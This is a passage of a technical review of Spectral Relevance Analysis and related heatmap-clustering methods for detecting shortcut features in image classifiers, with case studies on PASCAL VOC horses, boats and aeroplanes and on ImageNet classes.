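The even cloud of bird heatmaps may reflect a coherent strategy for classifying birds. The guide also takes it as a sign that the strategy is robust, but the plot can't show that, because a classifier that used the same bad feature in every picture could produce an even cloud too. SpRAy is best at exposing a strategy that the classifier applies to only some of a class's images, because the rest provide a contrast. To catch a fault that affects the whole class, someone has to inspect the main group as well as the outliers.

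### Scoring how cleanly a class splits

Reading eigenvalue plots is feasible for 20 classes but tedious for the 1,000 in ImageNet. Anders, Marinč and colleagues (2019) therefore added a separability score, τ, to rank classes for inspection. They computed it directly from the spectral embedding, using only the eigenvectors for the 32 smallest eigenvalues. The score appears in *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis*, the first version of the preprint later titled *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*.

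The score comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, which looks for the direction in which labelled groups differ most compared with the spread inside each group. Let x be a heatmap's position in the embedding, μ_c the mean position of cluster c, and μ the mean of all positions. Two matrices describe the spread:

- Within clusters: S_w = Σ_c Σ_(x in c) (x − μ_c)(x − μ_c)ᵀ
- Between clusters: S_b = Σ_c (μ_c − μ)(μ_c − μ)ᵀ

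For a direction v, the ratio (vᵀS_b v) / (vᵀS_w v) is large when the clusters' means lie far apart along v and the members of each cluster lie close together. The program finds the largest ratio for each k-means clustering, with K from 2 to 30, and τ is the average of these ratios. The analyst therefore doesn't have to choose one number of clusters for each class.

For the six heatmaps, the ratio computed from only the second eigenvector and the two true groups is about 353 when the link between the trios has weight 0.1. Raising the weight to 1 moves heatmaps 3 and 4 towards each other and lowers the ratio to about 5.7.

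A single τ value is hard to interpret on its own. K-means minimizes the spread within clusters, so τ is above zero even when the points form no distinct groups. The score also depends on the number of images, because duplicating every point in an embedding would double S_w, leave S_b unchanged and halve the ratio. Scores are therefore easiest to compare between classes of similar size, and most ImageNet classes are similar in size.

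A high τ does not necessarily mean that the classifier is doing something wrong. Distinct groups may reflect legitimate strategies, such as recognising some ships by their sails and others by their bows. Anders and colleagues found that a high τ in ImageNet was a useful sign of a possible artefact, but a low τ did not rule one out.

### Why a moving tag can escape

Both the eigengap and τ depend on the distances used to build the graph, which are calculated by comparing heatmaps cell by cell. Suppose each heatmap has a total relevance of 1, all in one cell. Two heatmaps that use the same cell are 0 apart, even if the classifier detected a tag in one image and a horse's hoof in the other. If the cells differ, the distance is √((1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)²) = √2, even if the classifier detected identical tags. It is √2 whether the cells are next to each other or in opposite corners.

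A tag that always appears in the bottom left corner therefore produces a tight cluster, but one whose position varies may not. Suppose the classifier recognises a horse from its body and spreads the relevance evenly over 25 cells, so that each gets 0.04. The distance from this heatmap to one with all its relevance on a tag in some other cell is √(1 + 25 × 0.04²), or about 1.02, which is less than the 1.41 between two heatmaps with tags in different cells. The tagged picture's nearest neighbours could then be ordinary horse pictures, and it may be grouped with them.

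Larger cells reduce the problem when shifts are small. In a picture 480 pixels wide, a 20×20 grid has cells 24 pixels wide and a 5×5 grid has cells 96 pixels wide, so a tag can move further in the 5×5 grid without leaving its cell. But a coarser grid is also more likely to put a tag and part of the horse in the same cell.

Comparing heatmaps by position works well for the artefacts that SpRAy first found, because websites tend to put copyright notices in the same corner and software adds padding along the edges. It works less well for artefacts whose position varies between images, such as a ruler next to a skin lesion. A list of artefacts that SpRAy has found is therefore likely to over-represent those with a fixed position.

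Shifts in position aren't a problem in tabular data, where each feature has its own column. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* applies SpRAy to predictions of concrete strength. One group contains predictions of high strength based on high cement content, and another contains predictions of low strength based on the concrete's young age.

### Distances that allow for movement

Anders and colleagues tried using the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, instead. It is the least work needed to turn one heatmap into the other by moving relevance as if it were piles of earth. On a 20×20 grid, two heatmaps with all their relevance in one cell each are 1 apart if the cells are neighbours and about 27 apart if they are in opposite corners. A small shift therefore gives a small distance, but heatmaps with tags in opposite corners are still far apart.

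They therefore used the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances between bright points in one heatmap with those in another. Moving, rotating or mirroring a pattern leaves these distances unchanged, so heatmaps of the same tag would match whichever corner it was in. But the measure still doesn't compare what the classifier detected. Any two single-cell heatmaps would have a distance of 0, so one centred on a tag could match one centred on a horse's eye.

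On ImageNet, this distance produced one group of great grey owls with relevance on the face and another of ring-neck snakes with relevance on the head and bright neck. It could find patterns in different places, but the researchers found its groups much harder to interpret than those based on Euclidean distance, where a shared bright region usually suggested what to look for. They returned to Euclidean distance for the rest of the study.

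### Clustering what the network detected

Another way to reduce the dependence on pixels is to cluster relevance from inside the network, which LRP already computes before it reaches the pixels. Neurons in higher layers tend to respond to more abstract patterns and to tolerate more variation in how those patterns look.

In their revised preprint, Anders and colleagues compared τ at the input and at several hidden layers of an ImageNet classifier. Laptop pictures separated most clearly at the input, where one cluster consisted of the same computer rendered from the same angle. Pictures of swimming trunks separated best at the fourth layer. An auditor who checked only the input, or only one hidden layer, could miss a group that would be clear at one of the others.

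Relevance in a hidden layer can still depend on where a feature appears in the image. A convolutional layer has many channels, each of which applies one learned filter across the whole image and records its response at each place. If a tag moves, its relevance may stay in the same channel but appear at a different place in that channel's map. Adding up the relevance over all places gives one number per channel and removes the tag's location.

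Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), introduced by Achtibat and colleagues, treats each channel as a possible concept, such as "fur" or "red spot", and shows where in the image it mattered. It runs LRP as usual down to a chosen layer, keeps the relevance of selected channels, sets the rest to zero, and continues down to the pixels. In the notation used for LRP, where zⱼₖ is the contribution of neuron j to neuron k in the layer above, the rule in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) becomes:

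Rⱼ←ₖ = (zⱼₖ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ) · δₖ · Rₖ

Here δₖ is 1 if neuron k belongs to a selected channel and 0 otherwise. In the small network from the earlier LRP example, x₂ scored zero because its contributions through the two hidden neurons, +2 and −2, cancelled. Two conditional heatmaps, one for each hidden neuron, would show these contributions separately.

A conditional heatmap alone doesn't show what its channel detects, so Achtibat and colleagues also show other images in which the channel was most relevant to the prediction, cropped to the parts that mattered. They choose images by relevance instead of activation because a channel can respond strongly without affecting the prediction. For the northern flicker, the ordinary heatmap was brightest on the head, but the most relevant channel responded to the dotted plumage on the bird's body. The researchers acknowledge that names such as "dots" and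 "black eyes" are their own interpretations of the examples.

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) presents prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), a method that uses these channel scores for a task close to SpRAy's. For each training image in a class, the method computes a vector with one relevance score per channel. It then fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the vectors as a chosen number of overlapping clouds, each with its own centre and spread. The centre of each cloud is a prototype, meant to represent one prediction strategy.

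Researchers can also compare a new prediction with the existing prototypes, as *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) does to label predictions as ordinary or outliers. SpRAy's graph contains only the heatmaps used to build it, so a new image has no position until the analyst extends or recomputes the embedding.

PCX is less flexible than SpRAy, though, because it assumes that each group forms a Gaussian cloud. Ng and colleagues had recommended spectral clustering partly because it does not make this assumption. Removing position can also hide a shortcut based on position, such as the rule that distinguished stars from moons by where they appeared in the picture. A single channel may respond to several unrelated patterns, so two images can share a channel without sharing a feature that a person would recognise.

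*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies CRP outside photography, to a network that takes DNA sequences as input. To get one score per filter, it adds up relevance along the sequence.

### Settings and software

An analyst who runs SpRAy has to choose several settings, and most of them differed between the original PASCAL VOC analysis and the later ImageNet analysis.

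| Choice | PASCAL VOC | ImageNet | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Input pixels | Input pixels, later also hidden layers | Whether groups reflect places in the picture or patterns the network learned |
| Pooling | Sums over 20×20 cells | None, 224×224 pixels | How far a feature can move before heatmaps stop overlapping |
| Neighbours, k | log(n) | 10 | How easily the graph breaks up, and how small a separate group can be |
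| Link weight | 1 if either heatmap is a neighbour of the other | 1 if both are, 0.5 if only one is | How strongly a one-sided match joins two groups |
| Clusters, K | Guided by the eigengap | 2 to 30, averaged for τ | Whether strategies merge or split |
| Picture | t-SNE from the graph | t-SNE or UMAP, a similar method, from the spectral embedding | Which groups stand out to a reader |

Von Luxburg says that none of her rules of thumb for these choices has a firm theoretical basis. The log(n) setting comes from results about when very large random graphs stay connected, and she offers it only as a first approximation for such graphs. For small and medium-sized graphs, she suggests trying several values. She also warns that spectral clustering can be quite sensitive to how the graph is built.

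Tests of SpRAy itself are more reassuring, though they cover only the datasets its developers tried. On PASCAL VOC, changing the grid size or the link weights made little difference. On ImageNet, values of k below 10 broke the graph into too many pieces, while larger values had little or no effect. An auditor working with other images would have to repeat these checks, and a group that appears under only one combination of settings deserves less trust.

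Public software makes the checks fairly easy. In their software paper, Anders and colleagues describe two programs that work with Zennit, their LRP package. One of them, CoRelAy, runs the clustering and includes a ready-made version of SpRAy. Its example keeps eight eigenvectors and runs k-means with 18 numbers of clusters. CoRelAy stores intermediate results, so changing one setting does not require recomputing the earlier steps. The researchers say one computer is generally enough, even for ImageNet.

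ViRelAy displays the results in a web browser and links the photographs, heatmaps, cluster labels, eigenvalues and two-dimensional plot. An analyst can switch between clusterings, select a group of points and view either the images or their heatmaps. The program can export the selection to a file, so a second person can open the same group and judge independently what its images have in common.

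## Case studies on PASCAL VOC: horses, boats and aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues first used SpRAy on two classifiers for the 20 PASCAL VOC classes, one based on Fisher vectors and the other a neural network. They had already discovered the copyright tags in the horse pictures by reading heatmaps from both models one at a time, so the SpRAy analysis of horses only needed to recover a known fault. The analysis of aeroplanes led them to a fault they had missed.

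### Two classifiers, nearly level on horses

The Fisher vector classifier consists of 20 separate models, each of which predicts whether one kind of object is present. The input is a greyscale version of the photograph, at most 480 pixels on each side. Local descriptors record the directions of edges in small patches. The classifier computes one Fisher vector for the whole image, one for each of three strips and one for each of four quarters, then joins the eight vectors end to end. Because each area has its own section of the combined vector, the final linear model can learn that a texture counts towards a class in one part of the picture but not in another.

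The researchers started with a general-purpose network trained on ImageNet. They replaced its output layer with one for the 20 PASCAL VOC classes and fine-tuned the network by continuing its training on PASCAL VOC photographs. They cut five overlapping squares from each photograph and added a mirror image of each, which produced 115,300 training pictures.

Both models were tested on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set and compared by average precision, which is calculated by ranking the test images by a model's score for a class. Average precision is 100% if every image that contains the class ranks above every image that doesn't, and it falls as images without the class move up the list.

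| Class | Fisher vector (%) | Neural network (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 | 1.15 |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 | 6.32 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08 | 88.08 | 9.00 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 | 24.46 |
| Dog | 42.28 | 76.17 | 33.89 |
| Bird | 45.90 | 80.77 | 34.87 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99 | 72.12 | 12.13 |

The network performed much better than the Fisher vector classifier overall, but the two performed almost equally well on horses. The network's heatmaps for horse pictures were brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were often brightest in the lower left corner, where the tag was.

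The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show why. The Fisher vector classifier learned only from the 2007 photographs. The network learned from the 2012 edition and, before that, from ImageNet, which has classes for zebras and sorrels (reddish horses). Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the earlier training taught the network features of real animals, while the 2007 training set was small and lacked variety. They also suspect that dividing the image into strips and quarters contributed, because it makes a rule about one corner easy to learn. These guesses are reasonable, but the researchers did not test them, for example by training the Fisher vector classifier without the strips and quarters.

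### Horses: a known fault recovered

Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues extended LRP to Fisher vector classifiers in *Analyzing Classifiers* (2016) and used it to look for flaws in the models and their data. They found the tag by inspecting individual heatmaps, three years before the SpRAy paper. The tagged pictures came from a single online collection of horse photographs, and the tag was at the bottom or bottom left of each picture.

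SpRAy later sorted the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horses into four groups, two of tagged pictures, one of pictures with hurdles, and one in which the classifier relied on the horse, usually with a rider. Lapuschkin and colleagues attributed the split between the two tagged groups to the shape of the photograph, but the later ViRelAy guide reports several small groups of tagged pictures for the same classifier, each with its own copyright notice. Both explanations could be right, but an auditor cleaning the dataset would need to know if there were several notices, because a search for one would miss the others. The guide also reports that the horses in the tagged pictures received little or no positive relevance, and sometimes negative relevance.

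To test whether the classifier depended on the tag, the researchers removed it from a photograph that the classifier had correctly labelled as a horse. The classifier no longer detected a horse, and the new heatmap lost the strong relevance in the corner but was otherwise unchanged. Removing the tag made practically no difference to the network's score or heatmap. When the researchers added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the classifier's label changed from "car" to "horse".

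These edits show that adding or removing the tag can change whether the classifier labels a picture as a horse. However, they cover only a handful of pictures, and the paper doesn't report how many of the tagged horses the classifier would miss without their tags. The meadow may also have brought the car picture close to being labelled a horse, since horses often stand on grass. Adding the tag to pictures of kitchens and streets would have shown whether it was enough without a background typical of horses.

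The effect does not seem to have been confined to the edited pictures. The researchers split the horse test images into those with the tag and those without, then measured recall, the share of horse images that a model detects. The Fisher vector classifier's recall was considerably higher for the tagged images. The network's recall was largely the same for both groups, which suggests that the tagged images were not simply easier for some other reason, such as coming from one collection.

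The evidence that the Fisher vector classifier relied on hurdles is weaker. It consists of the classifier's heatmaps and its higher recall on pictures that contained hurdles. The researchers did not remove hurdles from any horse picture or add them to other pictures.

### Would any tag have lit up?

A more recent experiment makes the edits more important to the horse case. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether attribution methods highlight a watermark because the model uses it or because it stands out. They took 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and made three versions of the dataset:

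- In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue.
- In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, so it was no clue at all.
- In the plain version, no picture had a watermark.

They trained convolutional networks on each version and measured the probability that a network would rate a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, which is 0.5 for guessing. Networks trained on the confounded version scored 0.92 on new pictures of the same kind but 0.79 on balanced ones, so they had learned to use the watermark. Networks trained on the balanced version scored about 0.89 on both.

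The researchers then computed heatmaps for test images with and without the watermark. For LRP, they used the ε and αβ rules with the same parameters as Lapuschkin and colleagues. They divided the average absolute relevance in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. On images with a watermark, this ratio was around 2 for all three kinds of network, including those trained without watermarks. On images without one, it was around 1. Whether a network came from the confounded or the balanced version accounted for only 3% of the variation in the LRP results.

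In this experiment, a bright watermark in a heatmap was almost no evidence that the network had learned the shortcut. The watermark was also the most prominent pattern across the heatmaps of watermarked pictures, whichever version the network had learned from. Clark and colleagues did not run SpRAy, but a program that groups heatmaps by their bright regions might well put these pictures together even if the watermark were harmless.

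This result may not apply directly to the horses, because Clark and colleagues used one type of convolutional network and no Fisher vector classifier. The horse study also contains evidence against applying it. The network's heatmap did not respond when the researchers removed the tag from the photograph, but if LRP highlighted every conspicuous mark, it should have highlighted the tag for both models. The researchers used different LRP rules for the two models, which could explain part of the difference. None of this affects the finding that the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed with the tag, because that finding doesn't depend on a heatmap.

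### Boats: evidence in the water

For boats, the Fisher vector classifier relied on water in the lower part of the picture. Boats below the horizon often received negative relevance because they covered some of the water. A person standing in front of the water also received negative relevance, even though almost a third of the boat pictures contain people. In one picture, masts that crossed the horizon received positive relevance. The network's heatmaps followed the shapes of the boats, including their sails, and often showed positive relevance for the people on board.

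SpRAy found one main group of Fisher vector heatmaps for boats, with one or two smaller groups loosely attached to it. The separation was much less clear than for the horse tags, as one might expect if the classifier used water in nearly every picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that it did use water for almost all the boat images, so an auditor has to inspect the main group to notice this.

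The closest the researchers came to editing water into or out of pictures was using a photograph of a shipwreck on land. The Fisher vector classifier found strong evidence against a boat and labelled the picture "aeroplane", while the network still found evidence for a boat in the outline of the wreck. This is weaker evidence than removing a tag, because a shipwreck on land differs from an ordinary boat picture in more than the missing water. Still, the Fisher vector classifier's failure would be expected if it relies on water.

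To compare the use of background across all the classes, the researchers used bounding boxes, rectangles that PASCAL VOC's annotators had drawn tightly around the objects. For each image they calculated

μ = (average relevance of positive pixels outside the boxes) / (average relevance of positive pixels inside the boxes)

If the positive pixels average 0.03 outside the boxes and 0.01 inside, μ is 3, which suggests the model relied mainly on the background. The researchers averaged μ over all images of a class. *Analyzing Classifiers* had already set out to measure the importance of context, so this part of the evidence does not depend on SpRAy either.

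The Fisher vector classifier had higher ratios than the network for most classes, and its ratios for boats and aeroplanes were especially high. The network's highest ratios were for indoor objects such as chairs, dining tables and sofas. These objects often appear together, so a model can learn to treat a chair as evidence for a table.

The ratio has some weaknesses. A rectangle around a sailing boat also contains a lot of sea and sky, which the ratio counts as "inside". The Fisher vector heatmaps are coarse, so some relevance spills across the box edges. The ratio also treats all background alike, whether it is a copyright tag, a hurdle or the sea.

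Lapuschkin and colleagues also plotted the ratio against average precision. They speculated that models score better on classes where they rely more on the object itself. The Fisher vector classifier did not fit this trend on boats and aeroplanes, where it scored well while relying heavily on the background. One of the two trend lines they drew for it leaves out both classes. These exceptions are the most important cases for an auditor, because someone who saw only the good scores would have little reason to look further.

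Most boats outside PASCAL VOC are also on water, so a rule based on water would work on most holiday photographs. It would tend to miss boats in a dry dock and to report boats when a camera is pointed at an empty stretch of sea.

### Aeroplanes: a fault in the preprocessing

The Fisher vector classifier similarly relied on background to identify aeroplanes. It recognised the aircraft themselves fairly reliably, but it also used smooth background in the top half of the picture as evidence, especially in the top left quarter. A tree or part of an aeroplane that interrupted the sky received negative relevance. The researchers could see this pattern in the t-SNE plot, but it was less apparent in the eigenvalues that SpRAy uses to select classes for inspection.

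The more surprising fault was in the network, which accepts only square images. To prepare a photograph, the researchers scaled its longer side to 256 pixels, filled the rest of a 256×256 square by copying the edge pixels outwards, and then cropped the result to the central 227×227 pixels. A wide 4:3 photograph shrinks to 256×192 pixels, so it gains 32 copied rows at the top and 32 at the bottom. After cropping, 35 of the 227 rows are still padding, about 15% of the network's input.

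A photograph of an aeroplane in flight often has plain sky along its top and bottom edges, so padding it with copies of those edge rows produces smooth blue bands. Padding a street scene the same way would produce streaks of many colours, so the padding became a clue to the class.

For the network's aeroplane heatmaps, the gaps between several of the smallest eigenvalues were unusually large, and the t-SNE plot showed a small separate group. The heatmaps in that group were bright along the top and bottom borders. The researchers had missed this artefact when reading heatmaps by hand, and they couldn't have found it in the original photographs because their preprocessing had added it.

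The researchers suspected that the network had learned to associate aeroplanes with smooth borders around them. To test this, they prepared the test images in six ways and compared the network's average "aeroplane" score for each with its score under the original preparation method.

| How the picture becomes square | Aeroplane images | Images without aeroplanes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy edge pixels outwards (original) | Baseline | Baseline |
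| Mirror the picture at its edges | Lower | Lower |
| Crop to the largest central square | Lower | Lower |
| Pad with sky blue | Lower, but less so than with cropping | Higher |
| Pad with one random colour | Lower, and considerably more so than with sky blue | Higher in examples |
| Pad with random noise | Lowest | Lower |

The cropping comparison is less informative than the others. Cropping removes padding, but it also cuts away part of the photograph and enlarges the rest, so a lower score could have several causes. Random noise and random colours both replace the natural border with an artificial one, and differ mainly in that noise is rough. The score fell more with noise, which suggests that smoothness matters, and it fell less with sky blue than with random colours, which suggests that colour matters too.

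Sky-blue padding raised the "aeroplane" score of images that contained no aeroplane, as expected if smooth, sky-like borders count as evidence for the class. This helps rule out the explanation that unfamiliar borders simply disrupt the network and lower its scores.

Plain padding raised the "aeroplane" score more at the top and bottom of an image than at the sides. The researchers compared the two using images without aeroplanes, which they divided into about 3,800 wide ones, which need padding at the top and bottom, and about 900 upright ones, which need it at the sides. The result fits the heatmaps, where the side borders received only weak relevance. The researchers point out that a camera aimed at the sky tends to leave the ground and rooftops out of the frame.

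The exact feature remains somewhat uncertain. The network also reacted strongly where two plain areas met, so a band of solid colour may have added an edge that it used as evidence. Lapuschkin and colleagues report average changes in score but not how many images changed label. They warn that the network might report many false aeroplanes on pictures from a camera pointed at the sky, but they did not test this.

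The researchers did not think the network depended mainly on the border. When they padded aeroplane pictures with noise, the score fell sharply, but the relevance in the middle of the heatmap stayed almost the same. The network's ratio of outside to inside relevance was also low for aeroplanes. From that ratio alone, a reader would have concluded that the network relied on the aircraft, which was broadly true but left out the border.

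### Would a simpler method have found the same faults?

Clustering the photographs directly takes much less computation than producing heatmaps, and it would make SpRAy unnecessary if it found the same groups. The horse photographs did not separate into those groups. The largest gap in their eigenvalues came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single connected group. The boat photographs grouped by visual similarity, and the only oddity was an outlying picture of a sunset.

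This was not a very demanding comparison for small artefacts, because the researchers shrank each photograph to 20×20 pixels, which nearly erases a small line of text. Heatmaps of the same size could still show a strong response to the tag because the researchers summed the relevance in each cell. A program that searched for repeated text in the full-size photographs might have found the tags without heatmaps, but it could not have shown which classifier relied on them.

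The network's heatmaps for horses are a more useful control because they come from the same photographs, with the same tags. They formed one connected group, with no separate cluster for the tagged images. The presence of tags in the data was therefore not enough to produce a cluster, at least with this network and the LRP rule the researchers used for it.

The aeroplane photographs did separate, mainly into aircraft against a clear blue sky and aircraft on the ground. The pictures in the border cluster also had blue skies, which are normal behind an aeroplane, so an auditor who clustered only the photographs might have seen this group without suspecting a problem. The heatmaps highlighted the edges of the frame.

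Another alternative is to compare models by their performance. Lapuschkin and colleagues adapted a method that Rajalingham and colleagues had used to compare people, monkeys and neural networks. They treated the network as the standard because it scored better overall, then looked for classes on which the Fisher vector classifier did much worse. It did much worse on birds, dogs and sheep, but not on horses, boats and aeroplanes, where relying on tags, water and sky had kept its scores high.

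The researchers then used the same approach within the horse class, comparing recall between images grouped by brightness, by how much of the picture the horse filled and by its approximate pose. They estimated pose from the angle of the bounding box's diagonal, which is 45° for a square box and closer to 90° for a tall, narrow one. They also grouped the images by the two features that the SpRAy results had suggested, the tag and the hurdles.

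Both models had higher recall on pictures with hurdles, but Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that the hurdles played no part in the network's decisions. They attributed its higher recall to the kind of picture in which hurdles appear. These pictures often showed a horse from the front in the middle of a jump, which gives a tall, narrow bounding box, and the network detected every horse in the group with the tallest boxes. Its heatmaps for those pictures were bright on the horse and the rider's knees but not on the hurdle, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the hurdle.

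The difference in recall alone could not show whether hurdles or pose was responsible, so they are right to be cautious about it. But their alternative explanation depends on the heatmaps being faithful. Painting out the hurdles and rerunning the network would have been a more direct test, as painting out the tags was.

Comparing recall works better for checking a suspected fault than for finding an unknown one. The researchers could split the images by tag only because they already knew about the tag. Comparing models also requires a second model without the fault, and two models trained on the same flawed images may well share it.

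### From three classes to an error rate

The tag and the padding are real faults, and the edited pictures are good evidence for both. It is much harder to say how often SpRAy would find such faults in other classifiers. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined 40 sets of heatmaps, one for each of 20 classes in two models, but they describe only a few in detail and edited images to test features in only two. They also used SpRAy on recordings of neural networks playing the Atari games Breakout and Video Pinball, where it separated different phases of play.

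The researchers selected classes for closer inspection partly by ranking them on the second-smallest eigenvalue, where a low value suggests separate groups. For the Fisher vector classifier, horses came first and boats second, with a noticeable gap after them. This is encouraging, although the researchers already knew about the horse tags when they made the ranking. For the network, aeroplanes came third. The paper reports no fault in the two classes ranked above them, so their high rankings may have been false alarms, or may have reflected legitimate strategies or unrecognised faults.

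Missed faults are even harder to count, because nobody had a complete list of the artefacts in PASCAL VOC to check the findings against. An auditor who skipped the optional t-SNE plot might have overlooked the Fisher vector classifier's reliance on smooth sky. Other faults may have gone unnoticed in the classes the paper does not discuss.

The comparison with manual inspection is also informal. The same team read the heatmaps first and used SpRAy afterwards, when they had more experience with both models. The paper doesn't report how many heatmaps they read for each class or how long they spent on them. A fairer test would give two groups of auditors the same classifier, let only one group use SpRAy, and count the faults each group found.

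## Screening the classes of ImageNet

Anders and colleagues used the separability score, τ, to decide which of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to inspect first. They posted the work in 2019 and published it in *Information Fusion* in 2022.

They studied a publicly available pretrained version of VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of learned weights. A fault in such a network can spread to other tasks, because developers routinely adapt networks trained on ImageNet (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023, *Mark My Words*).

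### Does a high score point to an artefact?

To check the ranking, Anders and colleagues examined 103 classes: the 20 with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. They judged by hand whether each class contained an artefact candidate, a suspected artefact that they had not yet tested. A high τ indicated artefact candidates, but the results in the other two groups were close to random, so a low τ does not show that a class is free of artefacts.

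This makes τ useful for choosing where to start. An auditor with time for 20 classes will probably find more problems by taking the top 20 than by picking 20 at random. But the ranking gives little help in deciding when to stop, because the random group mostly represents the middle of the list, where the researchers learned almost nothing from the score. An auditor who finds nothing wrong in the top 50 classes still has no good reason to trust the other 950.

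No independent list of ImageNet's artefacts existed, so the check measures how well τ agrees with the researchers' own opinions. Another person could easily disagree with them, for example about whether a mannequin's head in pictures of scarves is an artefact or ordinary context. In a group of 20 classes, changing one verdict moves the share of classes with candidates by five percentage points. The test would have been stronger with judges from outside the team who couldn't see the scores.

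The sample is also small. If half of the 63 random classes had contained candidates, the share for all of ImageNet could plausibly have been anywhere from about 38% to 62%. Neuhaus and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, similarly say that although the procedure scales to ImageNet, the analysis covers only a few spurious features in a subset of 100 classes. They also call the procedure complex.

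### What the suspicious clusters contained

Several of the clusters that Anders and colleagues describe have an obvious common feature:

| Class | What the pictures in the cluster share | Why it might be a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Nearly identical images of one computer | The network may have learned one product picture |
| Garbage truck | A watermark | It has nothing to do with trucks |
| Stole (a long scarf or shawl) | Mannequin heads | The head is not part of the garment |
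| Carton | Writing laid over the picture | Someone added it after taking the photograph |
| Mountain bike | A grey border | It lies outside the scene |
| Jigsaw puzzle | A pattern of interlocking pieces | The same pattern can cover a picture of anything |
| Swimming trunks | Men's upper bodies | The trunks are elsewhere in the picture |

Some entries are more clearly faults than others. The watermark on the garbage truck images is a clear fault because it has nothing to do with the truck. The laptop images do show laptops, so a network that looks at the computer is using the right object. But near-duplicates can make a class look easier than it is, especially if copies appear in both the training and the test images. The mannequin heads in the stole images are harder to judge, like the hurdles in the horse pictures, because shops often display stoles on mannequins.

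The artefacts also differ greatly in how common they are. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023) later studied two of them in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* and put the share of affected training images at 43.8% for the writing on cartons and 2.8% for the grey frame around mountain bikes.

At those rates, reading five randomly chosen carton heatmaps would give about a 94% chance of seeing at least one picture with writing on it. Reaching a similar chance for the mountain-bike frame would take about 105 heatmaps, so clustering saves much more work in finding the frame. In a class of 1,300 images, about 36 would have the frame, more than the 11 needed to form a fully separate group when each heatmap links to its 10 nearest neighbours.

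### The third cluster, and the fourth layer

After finding the right class, the auditor still has to choose which of its clusters to look at. The "swimming trunks" class had 32 clusters. The questionable one, with relevance on men's bare upper bodies, ranked third, behind clusters that reflected legitimate strategies, so an auditor who opened only the top cluster would have missed it.

The worst cluster won't necessarily come first. Product photographs with the trunks in the same place could separate very cleanly, while photographs of men on a beach vary in pose and background.

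Whether it is a fault to rely on the upper bodies is again partly a matter of judgement. They are good evidence that a picture was taken at a beach or pool, where people wear swimming trunks. But a network that relied on them might miss a pair of trunks on a hanger and wrongly detect trunks on a shirtless man in jeans. Anders and colleagues could call the cluster questionable without settling this.

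Anders and colleagues link an artefact's complexity to the layer that separates it best. For the laptop images this was the input, and for the swimming trunks it was the fourth layer. The laptops are nearly identical, so relevance falls on nearly the same pixels in each raw heatmap. A man's chest can appear anywhere in the frame and at any size, so the swimming trunks images are easier to group by relevance from a hidden layer.

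Linhardt and colleagues found a related pattern with a different measurement. They pasted the grey frame onto clean images and measured how easily the activations of the clean and altered versions could be told apart at each layer. For the mountain-bike task, the activations were easiest to tell apart near the input, as expected for something as simple as a border. This supports the idea that simple visual artefacts are easiest to isolate in early layers, although it did not test τ, which concerns clusters of heatmaps.

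A ranking based on input heatmaps would therefore tend to place borders and duplicate pictures above the upper bodies. Running the analysis at several layers reduces this bias, but the auditor then has several rankings to read for every class.

### Adding the artefact to every picture

To test whether the network's answers depended on the artefacts, Anders and colleagues added each one to every image in ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 images, 50 for each class, and measured the network's accuracy again. If the network treated an artefact as strong evidence for a class, adding it should make the network misclassify images from other classes as that class.

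Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers added the jigsaw pattern but barely changed when they added the garbage-truck watermark, although both features had produced recognisable clusters. How clearly a cluster stands out therefore does not measure how much the network depends on the feature.

This is partly because the links in SpRAy's graph do not measure how much the shared region contributes to the class score. A watermark in a fixed position can make a set of heatmaps more similar to one another than to the rest, even if most of the evidence in every picture comes from the truck.

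A jigsaw pattern can cover the whole picture, while a watermark usually covers a small part of it, so the pattern may disrupt the network by hiding or breaking up the object. Counting how many of the wrong answers were "jigsaw puzzle" distinguishes this disruption from reliance on the pattern. Reliance should concentrate the errors in that class, whereas disruption should scatter them across many. If the network answered "jigsaw puzzle" every time, its accuracy would be 0.1%.

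It is also debatable whether "jigsaw puzzle" would be the wrong answer, because a photograph of a dog with interlocking cuts across it looks a lot like a jigsaw puzzle of a dog. Many people would give this answer too, but the test counts it as an error because the official label is still "dog". The collapse is good evidence that the network uses the pattern, but much weaker evidence that it should not use it.

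The garbage-truck result could be misread in the opposite way, because accuracy changes only when the top-scoring class changes. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 14 for "cat" and 3 for "garbage truck", and adding the watermark raises the second score by 5 points. The classifier still answers "cat", by 14 to 8. If a blurred picture of a garbage truck scores 12 for "garbage truck" and 13 for "moving van", the same 5 points would change the answer from "moving van" to "garbage truck".

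The watermark might therefore affect how the network classifies some truck pictures without being strong enough to make it classify other pictures as trucks. Removing the watermark from the truck pictures that have it, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with a horse's copyright tag, would directly test its effect on them. The validation test shows that the watermark is unlikely to cause many errors on pictures of other things, which is probably what most users of the network would want to know first.

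### Trying to repair the network

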